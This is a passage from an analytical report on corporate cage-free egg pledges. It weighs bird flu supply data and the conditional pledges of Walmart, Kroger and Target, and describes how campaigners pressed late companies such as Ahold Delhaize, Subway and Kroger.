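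A 5% drop raised prices sharply because people buy nearly as many eggs when they cost more. The average retail price set a record of $4.82 a dozen in January 2023 and another of $6.23 in March 2025. By April 2026, shoppers were paying $2.25. Wholesale prices swung further, with USDA recording a fall for caged eggs from a peak of $8.17 a dozen on 3 March 2025 to $1.33 on 26 September.

The next table gives USDA estimates of the American flock, in millions of hens.

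| | Caged | Cage-free | Cage-free share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 219.4 | 111.1 | 33.6% |
| End of 2022 | 211.7 | 106.0 | 33.4% |
| End of 2023 | 197.7 | 123.9 | 38.5% |
| End of 2024 | 190.7 | 120.2 | 38.7% |
| End of 2025 | 166.0 | 140.5 | 45.8% |
| March 2026 | 169.4 | 146.4 | 46.4% |

Bird flu probably did slow the conversion, which gives the late companies' explanation some support. In data going back to 2012, the cage-free flock shrank only in 2022 and 2024. It grew by about 17 million hens a year in the three years before the outbreak and about 7 million a year in the four years after.

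However, bird flu explains less than half of the shortfall, even on the generous assumption that it caused the whole slowdown in cage-free growth. If the cage-free flock had kept growing by 17 million hens a year, it would have reached about 179 million by the end of 2025, or 54% of a total flock the size of 2021's. Estimates of the share that the pledges and state laws required range from two-thirds to three-quarters.

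### Losses in cages and in barns

Campaigners and journalists often answer the bird flu explanation by pointing out that most of the dead hens lived in cages. Tasting Table reports that roughly 75% of the hens lost were caged, at a time when about 55% of all hens were in cages. If both numbers covered the same period, a caged hen would have been about two and a half times as likely to die in the outbreak as a cage-free one.

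The two figures cover different periods. Tasting Table's 75% covers losses in "recent years", but the caged share of the flock was about two-thirds when the outbreak began and fell to 55% only in 2025. If the caged share averaged around 63%, a 75% share of losses would still mean that caged hens were lost at about 1.8 times the rate of cage-free hens.

The average also hides large differences between waves. BusinessMirror's *Cage-free chicken mandates are making it harder to restock eggs* reported in January 2023 that the latest wave had hit cage-free farms hard. The head of Egg Innovations, a large free-range producer, called supplies "very, very tight". The virus later hit California, where shops may sell only cage-free eggs. Johnson's *California egg prices up 70% as 2024 ends, HPAI to blame* reported nine outbreaks and almost six million dead laying hens there in December 2024 alone.

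USDA's reports break down the losses of 2025 and early 2026 by type of housing.

| | January to September 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens lost | 36.3 million | 15.2 million |
| Caged share of losses | 59% | 85% |
| Share of the caged flock lost | 11.8% | 7.8% |
| Share of the non-organic cage-free flock lost | 14.6% | 1.8% |

Barns did worse than cages in 2025 and far better in early 2026, probably because a few very large farms account for most of the losses, rather than because barns became safer over one winter. The 36.3 million hens lost in 2025 came from 44 outbreaks, an average of more than 800,000 hens each, so the figures depend heavily on which farms the virus happened to reach. Neither the campaigners nor the companies can draw a general rule about cages from these figures.

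For a company trying to buy cage-free eggs, the size of the flock after an outbreak matters more than the death rate. Cage-free farms lost 14.8 million hens in the first nine months of 2025, but farmers replaced them and added millions more, so the cage-free flock was 15.5% larger on 1 September than on 1 January. The caged flock shrank by 9.5% over the same period.

### What farmers were expecting

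WATTAgNet's publisher surveys the largest American egg producers every year, and WATTAgNet's *US cage-free egg pledges coming due, chaos not expected* reports the results of the survey covering 2023. Of 31 producers, 15 expected an ample supply of cage-free eggs in 2025 and 2026, 15 expected brief shortages, and one expected a shortage lasting several months. Of the 29 that answered a question about whether bird flu had delayed work on cage-free barns, 23 said their projects were on schedule, five reported delays of several months, and one was more than a year behind.

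In the next round, published in January 2025, 49% of producers expected no cage-free shortages and 48% expected only brief ones. Open Philanthropy used this result to argue that the "supply crisis" was an excuse. It is good evidence, but WATTAgNet's publisher didn't say when producers answered, and they may well have done so before the heavy losses of January and February.

The other weakness is that producers were predicting supply based on the orders they expected, and they did not expect companies to keep their pledges. In the earlier round, they forecast that 46.2% of hens would be cage-free in 2025, and the year ended at 45.8%. USDA thought the pledges and laws would require two-thirds. WATTAgNet explained that farmers would not build enough barns because they doubted that buyers would honour the pledges, and that the same doubt made it hard to borrow. If every company had tried to keep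 its pledge in 2025, there would have been a severe shortage. But the survey suggests that any one company willing to place a firm order could have got its eggs. Cargill's contracts and financing had dealt with both obstacles that WATTAgNet describes.

### Which delays fit the timing

A shortage can temporarily set back a company that is keeping its pledge. According to the Minnesota Star Tribune, Costco reported that 97% of its shell eggs were cage-free in fiscal 2022 and 92% the next year. It blamed bird flu and called the drop temporary. Costco's explanation is believable because the drop was small and came when cage-free farms were losing hens.

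The first months of 2025 were much worse. In five weeks the average advertised price of a dozen brown cage-free eggs rose from $2.50 to $7.99. Caged eggs never went above $4.28 in the same advertisements that year. USDA found no supermarket promotions of ordinary cage-free eggs in the first week of February, as grocers tried to make their stocks last. Denny's and Waffle House put surcharges on egg dishes. Target argued that cage-free eggs cost families too much, and Nevada and Arizona postponed their laws against caged eggs. A restaurant chain that switched to cage-free eggs that February would have paid a very high price for them, if it could find enough, and could hardly have asked its customers to pay more.

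The timing supports a pause in early 2025, and perhaps meeting a 2025 pledge some months late. A farm that lost its hens in February could have been back near full production around October, and one that lost them in the Arizona outbreaks in May would have needed until the end of the year. The Humane League concedes that the outbreak was an unexpected setback but denies that it was an obstacle throughout the ten years companies had to meet their pledges.

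The years before the outbreak are harder to excuse. Chick-fil-A had almost six years between its pledge and the first infected commercial flock. At a steady pace, it would have been a little over halfway to its goal by then. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that capacity for cage-free eggs exceeded demand and the premium was falling, so supply was not the constraint. Open Philanthropy says that neither Chick-fil-A nor US Foods had made much progress before bird flu arrived. The claim deserves some caution because Open Philanthropy gives no figures for either company and funds the campaigners, but Chick-fil-A could refute it by publishing its cage-free percentage for 2021.

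The recovery is a problem for Chick-fil-A too. By late September 2025 supermarkets were advertising cage-free eggs for less than caged ones, $2.73 a dozen against $2.87. Eggs that met California's rules were also cheaper at wholesale than ordinary caged eggs, and they were again in late March 2026, when Chick-fil-A still had nine months left to meet its pledge. Barns take longer than that to build, but by then a buyer didn't need new ones. In August 2026 the United States had a record 150.7 million cage-free hens, according to USDA figures published by Vesper, a commodity-data firm. According to LEAP, an egg-market forecaster cited in the same article, farmers had expanded too much in response to the pledges and state laws. Some producers were packing cage-free eggs as conventional ones to recover a little of their value.

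## The conditional pledges of Walmart, Kroger and Target

Restaurants choose which eggs they serve, but supermarkets usually sell both caged and cage-free eggs and let shoppers pick. A supermarket that misses its cage-free pledge can therefore say that its customers kept buying caged eggs. Walmart, Kroger and Target have all said something like this, and all three have also blamed supply and price. Walmart and Target included some of these reasons in their original pledges as condition clauses, which make a pledge depend on supply, price, customer demand or another outside factor.

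### The wording in 2016

| | Target | Kroger | Walmart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | January 2016 | 2 March 2016 | April 2016 |
| Promise for 2025 | 100% cage-free shell eggs | 100% cage-free egg supply chain | 100% cage-free egg supply chain |
| Softener | "working toward" | "goal", "transition to" | "goal", "transition to" |
| Supply condition | "based on available supply" | None | Yes |
| Affordability condition | None | None | Yes |
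| Customer demand condition | None | None | Yes |

Target's wording comes from the company statement quoted in Consumerist's *Target Will Sell Only Eggs From Cage-Free Hens By 2025* (2016), and Walmart's three conditions come from Fortune (2016). WATTAgNet called the supply condition "the now usual caveat" and remarked that Walmart had gone further by adding affordability and demand. Walmart's pledge was the most heavily qualified of the three. It was also the biggest, since Walmart and its warehouse chain, Sam's Club, sold over a quarter of American groceries.

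Kroger's pledge had no condition clause. In the statement, as republished in Kroger (2017), the company said it would work with suppliers to keep eggs "readily available, safely produced, and affordably priced for all of our customers". This describes how Kroger meant to make the switch and doesn't make the switch depend on price, though a company looking for a way out could read it that way.

Campaigners mostly ignored the qualifications. Feedstuffs reported that Kroger announced a "goal" after a five-week campaign by The Humane League. On the same day, Mercy For Animals (2016) announced that Kroger "Commits to Selling Only Cage-Free Eggs by 2025". When Walmart followed, the head of the Humane Society of the United States wrote that the era of caging hens was "officially sunsetting" (D'Innocenzio, 2016, *Wal-Mart pledges commitment to cage free eggs by 2025*, Associated Press). Campaigners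 wanted a clear victory to show the next company, and the supermarkets had no reason to correct them. Shoppers who read the headlines would have thought the promises much firmer than they were.

The wording also changed. An earlier version of Walmart's *Animal Welfare* page added a fourth condition to the 2016 goal, "subject to regulatory changes", and the company now calls the goal an "aspiration". Target's pledge became firmer for a while. In 2022, WATTAgNet reported that Target had made a "formal commitment" with yearly milestones, starting at 75% to 80% cage-free by the end of that year, though still "pending available supply".

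### How each company backed away

According to Open Philanthropy, Walmart backed away from its pledge first, presumably shortly before Kroger did in August 2022. Walmart said that its customers and suppliers "have not kept pace with our aspiration". In 2023, cage-free eggs made up 21% of its American egg sales. Walmart's *Animal Welfare* page now gives 30.4% for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026 and says that the company did not achieve the 2025 aspiration. It promises yearly progress figures but sets no new deadline.

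Kroger's *Animal Welfare Update* (2022) said the company did not expect to meet its 2025 goal and now expected about 70% of its eggs to be cage-free by 2030. Three months later, Kroger's *Laying Hen Welfare Update* (2022) said the company would decide later whether 100% cage-free was feasible. Earlier that year, WATTAgNet had listed Kroger among the grocers on track for 2025.

The new goal came with "tentative" milestones, and Kroger met the first two. It reached 33.6% of dozens in 2022 against a milestone of 33%, and 43.3% in 2024 against 41%, according to Kroger's *2025 Responsible Business Performance Summary* (2025). The 2025 milestone was harder, at 54%. Kroger took new state laws into account when it set this path, so those laws require part of the 70%.

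Target kept its 2025 goal longer. In 2023 it reported that bird flu had struck the two largest facilities producing cage-free eggs for its own brand. In July 2024, on the last page of its annual sustainability report, it said it would miss the goal. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Target won't meet its cage-free egg goal in 2025* (2024) reports that cage-free eggs made up 68% of Target's egg revenue that July, up from 57% a year earlier. The share had also been 57% at the end of 2021, so Target missed its first milestone by a wide margin.

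In April 2026 Target made a new pledge, which the campaign group Animal Equality (2026) welcomed. Target now promises on its *Animal Welfare* page that 100% of the eggs it sells will be cage-free by 2030, barring "large-scale disruptions" similar to those caused by bird flu. It gives a range for each year, from 57–61% of units sold by the end of 2026 to 85–90% in 2029. At least 200 stores are to stop selling caged eggs in October 2026.

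| | First said it would miss 2025 | Current aim | Cage-free share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | By August 2022 | No new date | 30.4% of shell egg sales, year to January 2026 |
| Kroger | August 2022 | 70% by 2030 | 43.3% of dozens, 2024 |
| Target | July 2024 | 100% by 2030 | Over half of units, 2026 |

The table's figures don't allow a precise ranking of the three companies. Walmart doesn't say whether its "sales" are cartons or dollars, and the difference can be large. At Kroger, cage-free eggs were 43.3% of the dozens sold but 55.9% of egg revenue, because they cost more. Target's 2024 figure of 68% was a share of revenue, while its 2026 figure of "over half" is a share of units, so its cage-free share may not have fallen.

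### Who decides whether the condition is met

A company can attach conditions to a pledge honestly, and most of the cage-free barns needed to meet these pledges did not exist in 2016. But neither Walmart nor Target said how short supply would have to be, what price would count as unaffordable or how it would measure demand. Neither named an outside judge, so each company decided for itself whether its conditions had been met, and it would have to pay for the change if they had.

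Kroger's statements show how hard it is for outsiders to check that judgement. In August and November 2022, Kroger said that the supply of cage-free eggs "continues to outpace customer demand". Yet its *Key Performance Data Tables* cite "supply constraints for cage-free eggs" as part of the reason that the cage-free share of its egg revenue fell that year. Supply may well have changed during the year or differed between regions, and bird flu was spreading. But Kroger gave opposite accounts of the same market in the same year, and it could have used either as a reason to delay.

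Target has better evidence than Kroger that it was short of eggs, because it could point to particular farms. Its broader claim in August 2024, that the global supply of cage-free eggs was "simply unable to meet demand", is less convincing. The Minnesota Star Tribune reported that advertised cage-free eggs cost only 26 cents a dozen more than conventional ones at the time. A severe shortage confined to cage-free eggs should have made the difference larger.

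Large supermarkets also influence the conditions they are waiting for. Farmers build barns when they expect orders, so a chain that waits for supply before ordering helps keep supply low. The chain sets the shelf price, which determines whether customers can afford its eggs. It also affects what they buy by choosing how many cartons of each kind to stock, where to put them and which ones to advertise.

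In September 2016, Kroger launched a cheaper cage-free line. In the company's announcement, one of its vice presidents said that "we need to start attracting customers to cage-free eggs now". Fortune reported that Kroger kept the price down by using an ordinary printed carton instead of the fancier kind usually used for speciality eggs. Even so, a dozen cost $2.49 in one Michigan township, about a dollar more than Kroger's standard eggs.

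The demand condition is the strangest of the three, because a promise to stop selling caged eggs makes a difference only if some customers would otherwise keep buying them. If Walmart waits until all its customers have chosen cage-free eggs, the pledge adds nothing. A more sensible reading is that Walmart feared shoppers would go to a competitor for cheaper eggs and buy the rest of their groceries there too. That is a real risk for a chain that moves alone, but Walmart could have dealt with it by making its pledge depend on what its main competitors did, which anyone could check.

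Walmart owns Sam's Club and made the same pledge for it, with the same conditions. Sam's Club had reached 67% cage-free by the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, more than twice Walmart's share, and all its own-brand shell eggs were cage-free. The two chains have different customers and Sam's Club stocks fewer products, so the change would probably be harder for Walmart's stores. Still, the gap suggests that a national shortage of eggs did not keep Walmart at 30%.

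### The price gap in Chicago and Michigan

Target has argued that caged eggs are the most affordable protein it can offer families. In June 2025, Open Philanthropy found that the cheapest dozen cage-free eggs at a Target in Chicago cost $4.69 and the cheapest caged dozen $2.99, a difference of $1.70. Cage-free eggs cost only 19 cents more per dozen to produce. If the shelf prices had differed by the same amount, the cage-free dozen would have cost $3.18.

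In neighbouring Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, Target was selling a cage-free dozen for $2.99. Open Philanthropy found the same pattern at every other supermarket chain it checked. Where stores could sell both kinds, cage-free eggs cost between $1 (at Kroger) and $2.50 (at Publix) more than caged eggs. Where stores could sell only cage-free eggs, they cost the same as caged eggs elsewhere.

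Open Philanthropy suggests that supermarkets take a bigger margin on cage-free eggs because some shoppers will pay it. In states that ban caged eggs, the basic cage-free carton has to suit all shoppers, so supermarkets price it low and use organic or pasture-raised eggs as the expensive option. This is ordinary retail pricing and fits the figures well. If this explanation is right, much of the premium on cage-free eggs exists because supermarkets sell caged eggs beside them, so a supermarket that cites the premium as a reason to keep selling caged eggs is citing something its own pricing partly created.

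But a few shelf prices can't prove that. They come from one moment in an unusually volatile year, and by September the premium had disappeared from supermarket advertisements. The 19 cents is a difference in production costs. The supermarket may have paid its supplier a much larger premium, in which case some of the extra margin went to the egg company. Supermarkets also sometimes sell eggs at little or no profit to attract shoppers, so $2.99 in Michigan may not have covered Target's costs. A proper test would use wholesale and retail prices from many stores over several years.

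Kroger's yearly figures allow a rougher check across a whole company. In 2024, eggs from cage-free or better housing made up 43.3% of the dozens it sold and 55.9% of its egg revenue, so the average dozen sold for about 1.7 times as much as the average caged dozen. Kroger's *Laying Hen Welfare* (2026) puts the extra production cost of its cage-free eggs at only about 30%. The comparison somewhat overstates the critics' case, because "or better" includes organic and other eggs that cost more to produce. The data also aren't entirely reliable, since Kroger's 2022 figures imply that cage-free dozens were slightly cheaper than caged ones that year, which is hard to believe.

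### The argument from low-income shoppers

Kroger says that for millions of families the extra cost can mean choosing between eggs and other essential groceries. Walmart warns that higher prices may fall hardest on low-income customers who rely on eggs for protein. How serious this is depends on the price gap those customers would face. A household that buys a dozen eggs a week would pay about $10 a year more if the price rose by 19 cents, and about $88 more if it rose by $1.70. The larger sum would matter to a poor family. But in the Michigan comparison the cheapest carton cost the same as it did in Chicago, so at those prices a shopper on a tight budget would have paid no more.

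Absorbing the difference would be expensive for a large chain. McInnis (2026), in *Kroger chose cages. Now it's facing a global reckoning*, an article for the group leading the 2026 protests against Kroger, says the company's decision leaves up to 12 million hens in cages. At 300 eggs a year each, those hens would lay about 300 million dozen, and an extra 19 cents a dozen would come to about $57 million a year. By comparison, Kroger expected to spend about $45 million on its entire plan from 2022 to 2030. The hen count is a campaigner's upper estimate, so the yearly cost may be much lower, but it is still large enough to explain why a company might hesitate once the pressure eased.

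Target has raised a more specific problem with WIC, a federal programme that helps low-income women buy food for themselves and their young children. WIC lets states decide which eggs it will cover, and in 2024 more than a dozen states did not allow cage-free eggs. If a shop in one of those states had sold only cage-free eggs, WIC customers could not have used their benefits to buy eggs there. This obstacle is real, but supermarkets can help to remove it. Target supported rule changes in Minnesota, which approved cage-free eggs in April 2025, and in New York.

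The retailers most often reply that shoppers can already choose cage-free eggs and mostly choose the cheaper carton. Kroger has evidence for this. It says it cut prices, ran promotions, advertised cage-free eggs in its weekly circulars and gave them the best shelf space. Cage-free eggs still rose only from 23.1% of the dozens it sold in 2019 to 27% in 2021. A survey published in the magazine Choices also found that price mattered most to egg buyers. People who tell pollsters they dislike cages often still buy caged eggs.

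In a poll of more than 1,200 Target customers, 82% thought chickens should live in open barns without cages, but 66% misidentified the labels of cage-free cartons or weren't sure. Open Philanthropy complains that American supermarkets don't label caged eggs as caged and let producers cover the cartons with reassuring phrases. In Britain, most eggs carry a stamp showing how the hen lived, and a 3 means a cage. Clear labels alone might not change much when caged eggs are a dollar cheaper. But Kroger and Walmart can't treat sales as a reliable measure of what customers want while so many customers don't know which eggs are cage-free.

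### Retailers that finished, and whether firmer wording helped

Some American retailers have stopped selling caged eggs. Open Philanthropy lists Amazon, Costco, Sprouts, Trader Joe's and Whole Foods, and The Minnesota Star Tribune adds the pharmacy chains Walgreens and CVS, which finished years before their deadlines. The switch was easier for most of these companies than for Walmart. Eggs are a minor product for a pharmacy, and Whole Foods had sold only cage-free eggs for years. Costco is the best comparison for Walmart, Kroger and Target, because it stopped selling caged eggs even though it sells eggs in bulk and competes hard on price.

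Albertsons dropped its pledge more quietly. In March 2016, Albertsons (2016) announced that it was working "toward a goal" of buying only cage-free eggs by 2025, "based on available supply". According to Open Philanthropy, by mid-2025 it was still publishing progress figures but had removed the promise to reach 100%.

British supermarkets did better on the whole. Open Philanthropy counted seven of the ten largest as having stopped selling caged eggs. *Retailers are still stocking eggs from caged hens*, Howes's article for the consumer group Which?, gives slightly lower figures, some of them out of date. Six chains had stopped selling caged shell eggs, but only M&S, Waitrose, Sainsbury's and Co-op had also stopped using caged eggs as ingredients. Those four made the change between 2002 and 2010, so the 2025 deadline was not the reason. Tesco's shell eggs were 68% cage-free and Asda's were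 73%.

Iceland, a British supermarket chain, made its pledge in 2016 and had reached 29% cage-free for shell eggs and 68% for egg ingredients. In 2025 it said that supply chain problems and the rising cost of living had made the deadline unachievable, and it later moved the deadline to June 2027. Its rival Farmfoods dropped its pledge, saying it couldn't get enough cage-free eggs "at an acceptable cost". Both compete mainly on price, as Walmart does, which partly supports the worry about losing customers. But Aldi also competes on price, and all its British shell eggs were cage-free.

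Nobody appears to have measured whether companies kept unconditional pledges more often than conditional ones. The American cases suggest that the wording mattered less than one might expect. Walmart, Target and Albertsons made conditional pledges and missed the deadline. But Kroger gave up on its unconditional pledge more than three years before the deadline, and Chick-fil-A's unconditional pledge is in doubt. WATTAgNet noted in 2016 that Costco had set no timeline, which should have made its pledge the weakest, but Costco still fulfilled it.

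Seven or eight well-known companies are too few to settle the matter. A researcher could test it by marking which pledges in the ChickenWatch database contain conditions and comparing the fulfilment rates of conditional and unconditional pledges. The comparison would have to be within one kind of business, because supermarkets had a harder job than pharmacies or hotels and may also have attached conditions more often. Even then, a company that expects to struggle is more likely to ask for a condition, so a lower rate among conditional pledges wouldn't show that the conditions caused the failures. The researcher would also need the original 2016 texts, because Walmart has since added a condition to its account of what it promised.

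## Ahold Delhaize, Subway and the campaigns against late companies

When a company misses its cage-free deadline, advocates can give up on the pledge or run a re-campaign, a new pressure campaign against a company that has already made the promise. In June 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that American groups were concentrating first on the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize and the sandwich chain Subway. Ahold Delhaize had moved its deadline back seven years. Subway still said it would finish on time but had not published a progress figure since 2020. Advocates declared victory over both within nine months, though the two companies made very different concessions.

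### Seven more years for Ahold Delhaize

The Dutch-Belgian company Ahold Delhaize has more than 2,000 American stores, which trade as Food Lion, Stop & Shop, Giant Food, The Giant Company and Hannaford. According to Sustainable Food Business' *Ahold Delhaize publishes cage-free timeline across US operations following activist pressure*, the company pledged in 2016 to make its own-brand eggs cage-free by 2022, and in 2019 it promised the same for all its eggs by 2025. It missed the first deadline. On 2 December 2024, Ahold Delhaize USA (2024) announced that it would miss the second because of "industry supply, affordability and customer demand". Walmart's 2016 pledge had included the same three factors as conditions. Ahold's new target was for 70% of the shell eggs it sold to be cage-free by 2030 and 100% by 2032.

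The protests began that month, with advocates demanding that the company honour its pledge and publish its progress. Animal Equality's *Animals need you now. Help them with this one action* describes protests at other companies that shared board members with Ahold, including the jeweller Pandora. Groups ran Super Bowl advertisements in New England and protested at the headquarters near Amsterdam, according to Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren't cage-free* (2026). The Humane League's *Ahold Delhaize Commits to Ending the Extreme Confinement of Hens* reports more than 250 protests and other actions and over 100,000 messages to the company in 15 months. The Humane League's supporters also flew banners over the Boston Marathon and turned up at golf tournaments. *Finally some good news*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits nine organisations.

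Ahold responded in August 2025 with a progress update, Ahold Delhaize USA's *Advancing Animal Welfare* (2025), which reported that more than 65% of its egg "assortment" was cage-free but did not give the cage-free share of sales. In November, Hannaford was still calling the campaign misguided. The two sides then negotiated for a week and announced an agreement on 3 March 2026. The table compares the agreement's terms with what the company had promised 15 months earlier.

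| | December 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All eggs cage-free | End of 2032 | 2032 |
| Share of cartons sold | 70% by 2030 | 35% in 2026, 56% in 2028, 70% in 2030 |
| Caged varieties on the shelf | Fewer, with no figure | 30% fewer in 2026, 60% in 2028, 75% in 2030, none in 2032 |
| Progress reports | Every year | Every year, including sales |
| Signs for cage-free eggs | A trial in 2025 | All stores by the end of September 2026 |

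The Humane League told its supporters that Ahold had "officially committed to a total ban", but the deadline was one Ahold had set for itself in 2024. Several of its chains were already putting up the signs by August 2025, and the company had promised yearly reports from the start, although Vox wrote that it hadn't. A company spokesperson told Vox that Ahold had shared more detail about "previously announced plans", which is a fair description of the agreement.

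The extra detail may still matter a lot. Josh Balk, who now runs The Accountability Board, called the change "night and day" and said Ahold had the strongest policy of any conventional American grocer. Under the policy Ahold had before March 2026, nobody could have shown it was behind schedule until the end of 2030. Now it has a target to meet every two years, and campaigners have a reason to resume their campaign if it misses one.

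The agreement also led the company to publish the figure that the August update had left out. Ahold Delhaize USA's *Advancing Animal Welfare* (2026) reports that cage-free eggs made up 25% of the cartons it sold in 2023 and 2024, 29% in 2025 and 31% in January 2026. They made up 65% of the egg varieties it stocked. The two measures are easy to confuse. Sustainable Food Business gave the milestones as 75% cage-free by 2026 and 85% by 2028, which are shares of the varieties on sale. The corresponding targets for cartons sold are 35% and 56%.

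Ahold has left much of the work until late. It gained four percentage points in 2025 and needs six more in 2026, then about ten a year until 2028, seven a year until 2030, and 15 a year in the last two years. The final step is also subject to state rules on WIC food benefits, and the company still talks of balancing its progress against supply and customer demand. Its report on the 2026 milestone, expected early in 2027, will be the first real evidence of whether the campaign changed what it buys.

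Campaigners hoped the agreement would move other grocers too. *Finally some good news* claimed that competitors were watching to see whether they would have to follow, and Target made its new pledge for 2030 about a month later. Humane World for Animals' *Tell Kroger go cage free* credits pressure for both the agreement and Target's pledge. The timing is consistent with the agreement influencing Target, but campaigners were also pressing Target directly, and it may already have been planning its announcement.

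### Subway's five months

In December 2015 Subway said it would stop using eggs from caged hens in its North American restaurants by 2025, according to Fortune's *Subway to switch to cage free eggs by 2025* (2015). It last reported a progress figure in 2020, of 27%. After that it said only that it was on track, "subject to market availability". The Humane League's *Stop animal cruelty in Subway's supply chain* (2025) objected that this condition left Subway unaccountable.

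The Humane League opened its campaign in spring 2025 with *Keep Your Promise* (2025). It asked Subway to say how far it had got and to publish a plan for the rest. It held protests around the country and concentrated on the cities where Subway has its headquarters. When a new chief executive, Jonathan Fitzpatrick, started work on 28 July, the group asked supporters to email him that day, in *New CEO starts at Subway* (2025). It also went after the chain's promotional deal with the film *Happy Gilmore 2*, in *Is Subway trying to profit from empty promises to its customers?*

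Subway gave in after five months. The Humane League announced in *Subway on Track for 100% Cage-Free Across 22,000 Locations By Year End* (2025) that the chain would use only cage-free eggs in the United States by 1 November 2025. In Canada, 75% of its restaurants had already switched, and the group expected the rest to follow by the end of the year. Fusaro (2025) reported the news on 24 September in *Subway On Track For 100% Cage-Free Eggs by Nov. 1* and attributed all of it to The Humane League. The announcement was a forecast from the side that wanted to claim a win. In January 2026 the Open Wing Alliance published a list of restaurant companies that had not confirmed meeting their 2025 deadlines. Subway wasn't on it, which suggests that the chain finished switching in North America. But Subway also had pledges due in 2025 in seven Asian markets, so the list may just have been selective.

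It is hard to judge how much the campaign changed. If Subway was telling the truth when it said it was on track, the protests mainly produced an announcement. If it was still near 27%, it converted most of its supply in a few months. A buyer of its size could have found the eggs that quickly. The Humane League puts Subway's supply at about 340,000 hens, roughly 0.1% of the American flock, and by that September supermarkets were advertising cage-free eggs for less than caged ones. In either case, the public learned something within five months that Subway had not disclosed in the previous five years.

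### Kroger and the hotels

Kroger has held out longer. Animal Equality has been campaigning since at least May 2026 against the company's decision to replace its 100% goal with 70% by 2030. CityBeat (2026) reported that protesters with whistles and drums were outside the Cincinnati headquarters every workday as employees arrived and left. On 23 September police arrested nine of them, eight of whom had chained themselves to the entrance. The next day the group held a press conference at the office it had opened in the city (Steffen 2026, *Protesters arrested outside Kroger headquarters speak to motives, next steps*; McInnis). In October an activist confronted Kroger director Nora Aufreiter outside the New York Stock Exchange.

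The tactics against Kroger come largely from the Ahold campaign. Animal Equality is asking companies such as Dell and Scotiabank to drop Kroger's leaders from their boards. Mercy For Animals' *Atlanta and Chicago Press Kroger to Restore Its Cage-Free Commitment* describes a second campaign, whose goal is a path to 100% cage-free with yearly milestones. By early November 2026 Kroger had not agreed to a meeting, and Animal Equality was still asking supporters, in *Greg Foran* (2026), to email the chief executive and request one.

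Renewed campaigns against hotel chains have had mixed results. In mid-2025 Open Philanthropy named Marriott and Best Western as targets of new campaigns over their worldwide cage-free pledges. Marriott had removed its promise to reach 100% cage-free eggs. Best Western still insisted it would finish that year but had published no update for years. Marriott has since reported that cage-free eggs made up about 91% of its 2025 egg spending at the American hotels it manages, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026). The figure excludes hotels run by franchisees.

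Radisson faced similar pressure, with activists protesting outside its hotels from Colombia to Tanzania, according to The Humane League's *What the Open Wing Alliance Made Possible in 2025*. The following April, Radisson said it would work on implementation "rather than setting additional time-bound public targets" where it saw no credible path.

### Scorecards and their blind spots

Advocates can't protest outside every late company, so they also publish lists. The Humane League's "Eggsposé" covers American companies. The first edition graded restaurants in 2025, and The Humane League named Subway, Wendy's and Chick-fil-A among its laggards shortly before it began the Subway campaign, so other companies on the list have reason to think they might be next. In 2026 the group split the report by sector, and the manufacturers' edition has a Hall of Fame and a Hall of Shame. The Open Wing Alliance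 publishes two lists on worldwide pledges. In "Fair and Fowl" it names a best and worst company in each of five sectors, and in "Rotten Eggs" it lists restaurant companies.

The lists also keep a record of pledges that companies delete. Without one, it would soon look as if the companies had never made them. In its report on manufacturers, The Humane League (2026) recorded that the dairy company HP Hood, Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods had all taken down their pledges and published no progress.

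The lists need careful reading, though, as evidence of who has kept a promise. Shake Shack is the clearest example. In September 2025 The Humane League included it among the chains that had met their cage-free goals in the United States. Four months later the Open Wing Alliance (2026), which The Humane League founded, put Shake Shack on its Rotten Eggs list. Both could be right if the company had met its goals in the United States but not abroad. But the Alliance first described the listed companies as not having "published fulfillment" and then said they were still buying eggs from caged hens. A company that hasn't reported may well be using caged eggs, but the Alliance can't know that from the lack of a report alone.

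The scope of the accusation against Aldi is also easy to mistake. The Humane League's *Tell Corporate Execs* accuses Aldi Süd and five other global companies of "walking away" from their pledges. Aldi Süd owns Aldi's British stores, where all the shell eggs are cage-free. A British shopper who saw only the accusation would be misled about those eggs.

The Humane League's *Here Are the Food Manufacturers That Kept Their Word to Animals* (2026) lists PepsiCo among the companies that say every egg they use is now cage-free. That claim presumably concerns the United States. The article also reports that PepsiCo expects to meet part of its global pledge by replacing eggs with substitutes. This is a good way to keep the pledge, since a recipe without eggs needs no caged hens, but it also means a company can reach 100% without buying many more cage-free eggs.

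Graders also use different standards. *Supermarket Scorecard 2024* (2024), from the American animal charity ASPCA, raised the overall scores of Kroger and Albertsons because they had made progress on cage-free eggs since the year before. Kroger's critics instead judged it against its 100% cage-free goal, which it had abandoned two years before the scorecard, but Kroger could cite its higher score and ignore them.

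### Shareholders and state officials

Investors can raise a broken pledge at a company's annual meeting by filing a proposal for shareholders to vote on. The Accountability Board does this regularly. In its proposal at Wendy's, it said that 94% of the chain's American eggs still came from caged hens and that the cage-free share had risen by less than one percentage point since 2021, according to *Cage free eggs at The Wendy's Company*, an entry in the database of the investor network PRI. The Board also said that Wendy's had reinterpreted its 2016 pledge to cover only the restaurants that served breakfast that year.

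Winning such a vote would be unusual. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that only about 7% of the proposals voted on in 2026 won a majority. The Accountability Board did win two votes, according to Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026), but those proposals concerned limits on directors' power to issue a special class of shares, not eggs. The threat of a vote is probably more useful than the vote itself, because a company may offer something to get the proposal withdrawn.

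MTY, a Canadian restaurant company, appears to have broken a promise that led a shareholder to withdraw a proposal. In 2016 it pledged to use only cage-free eggs by 2025. When a shareholder proposal asked it to disclose its progress, MTY published a statement in March 2023 promising a roadmap that July. The shareholder then withdrew the proposal, giving up a vote on it. MTY did not publish the roadmap by the end of July, and it took the statement down. This account comes from a later shareholder proposal in the PRI database, so it gives only one side of the story.

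Consumer-protection law has played a smaller part. CityBeat reported that in 2023 an official in the Michigan attorney general's office wrote to Kroger's chief executive that shoppers were buying caged eggs believing they were cage-free, and asked for clear signs in its stores. The complaint was about confusing cartons rather than the broken pledge. A pledge is hard to challenge as deceptive because the company can say it intended to keep it at the time. A claim to be "on track" is easier to challenge because it describes the present and can be false when the company publishes it. Subway and Kroger both made such claims for years.

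### Whether publishing progress helps

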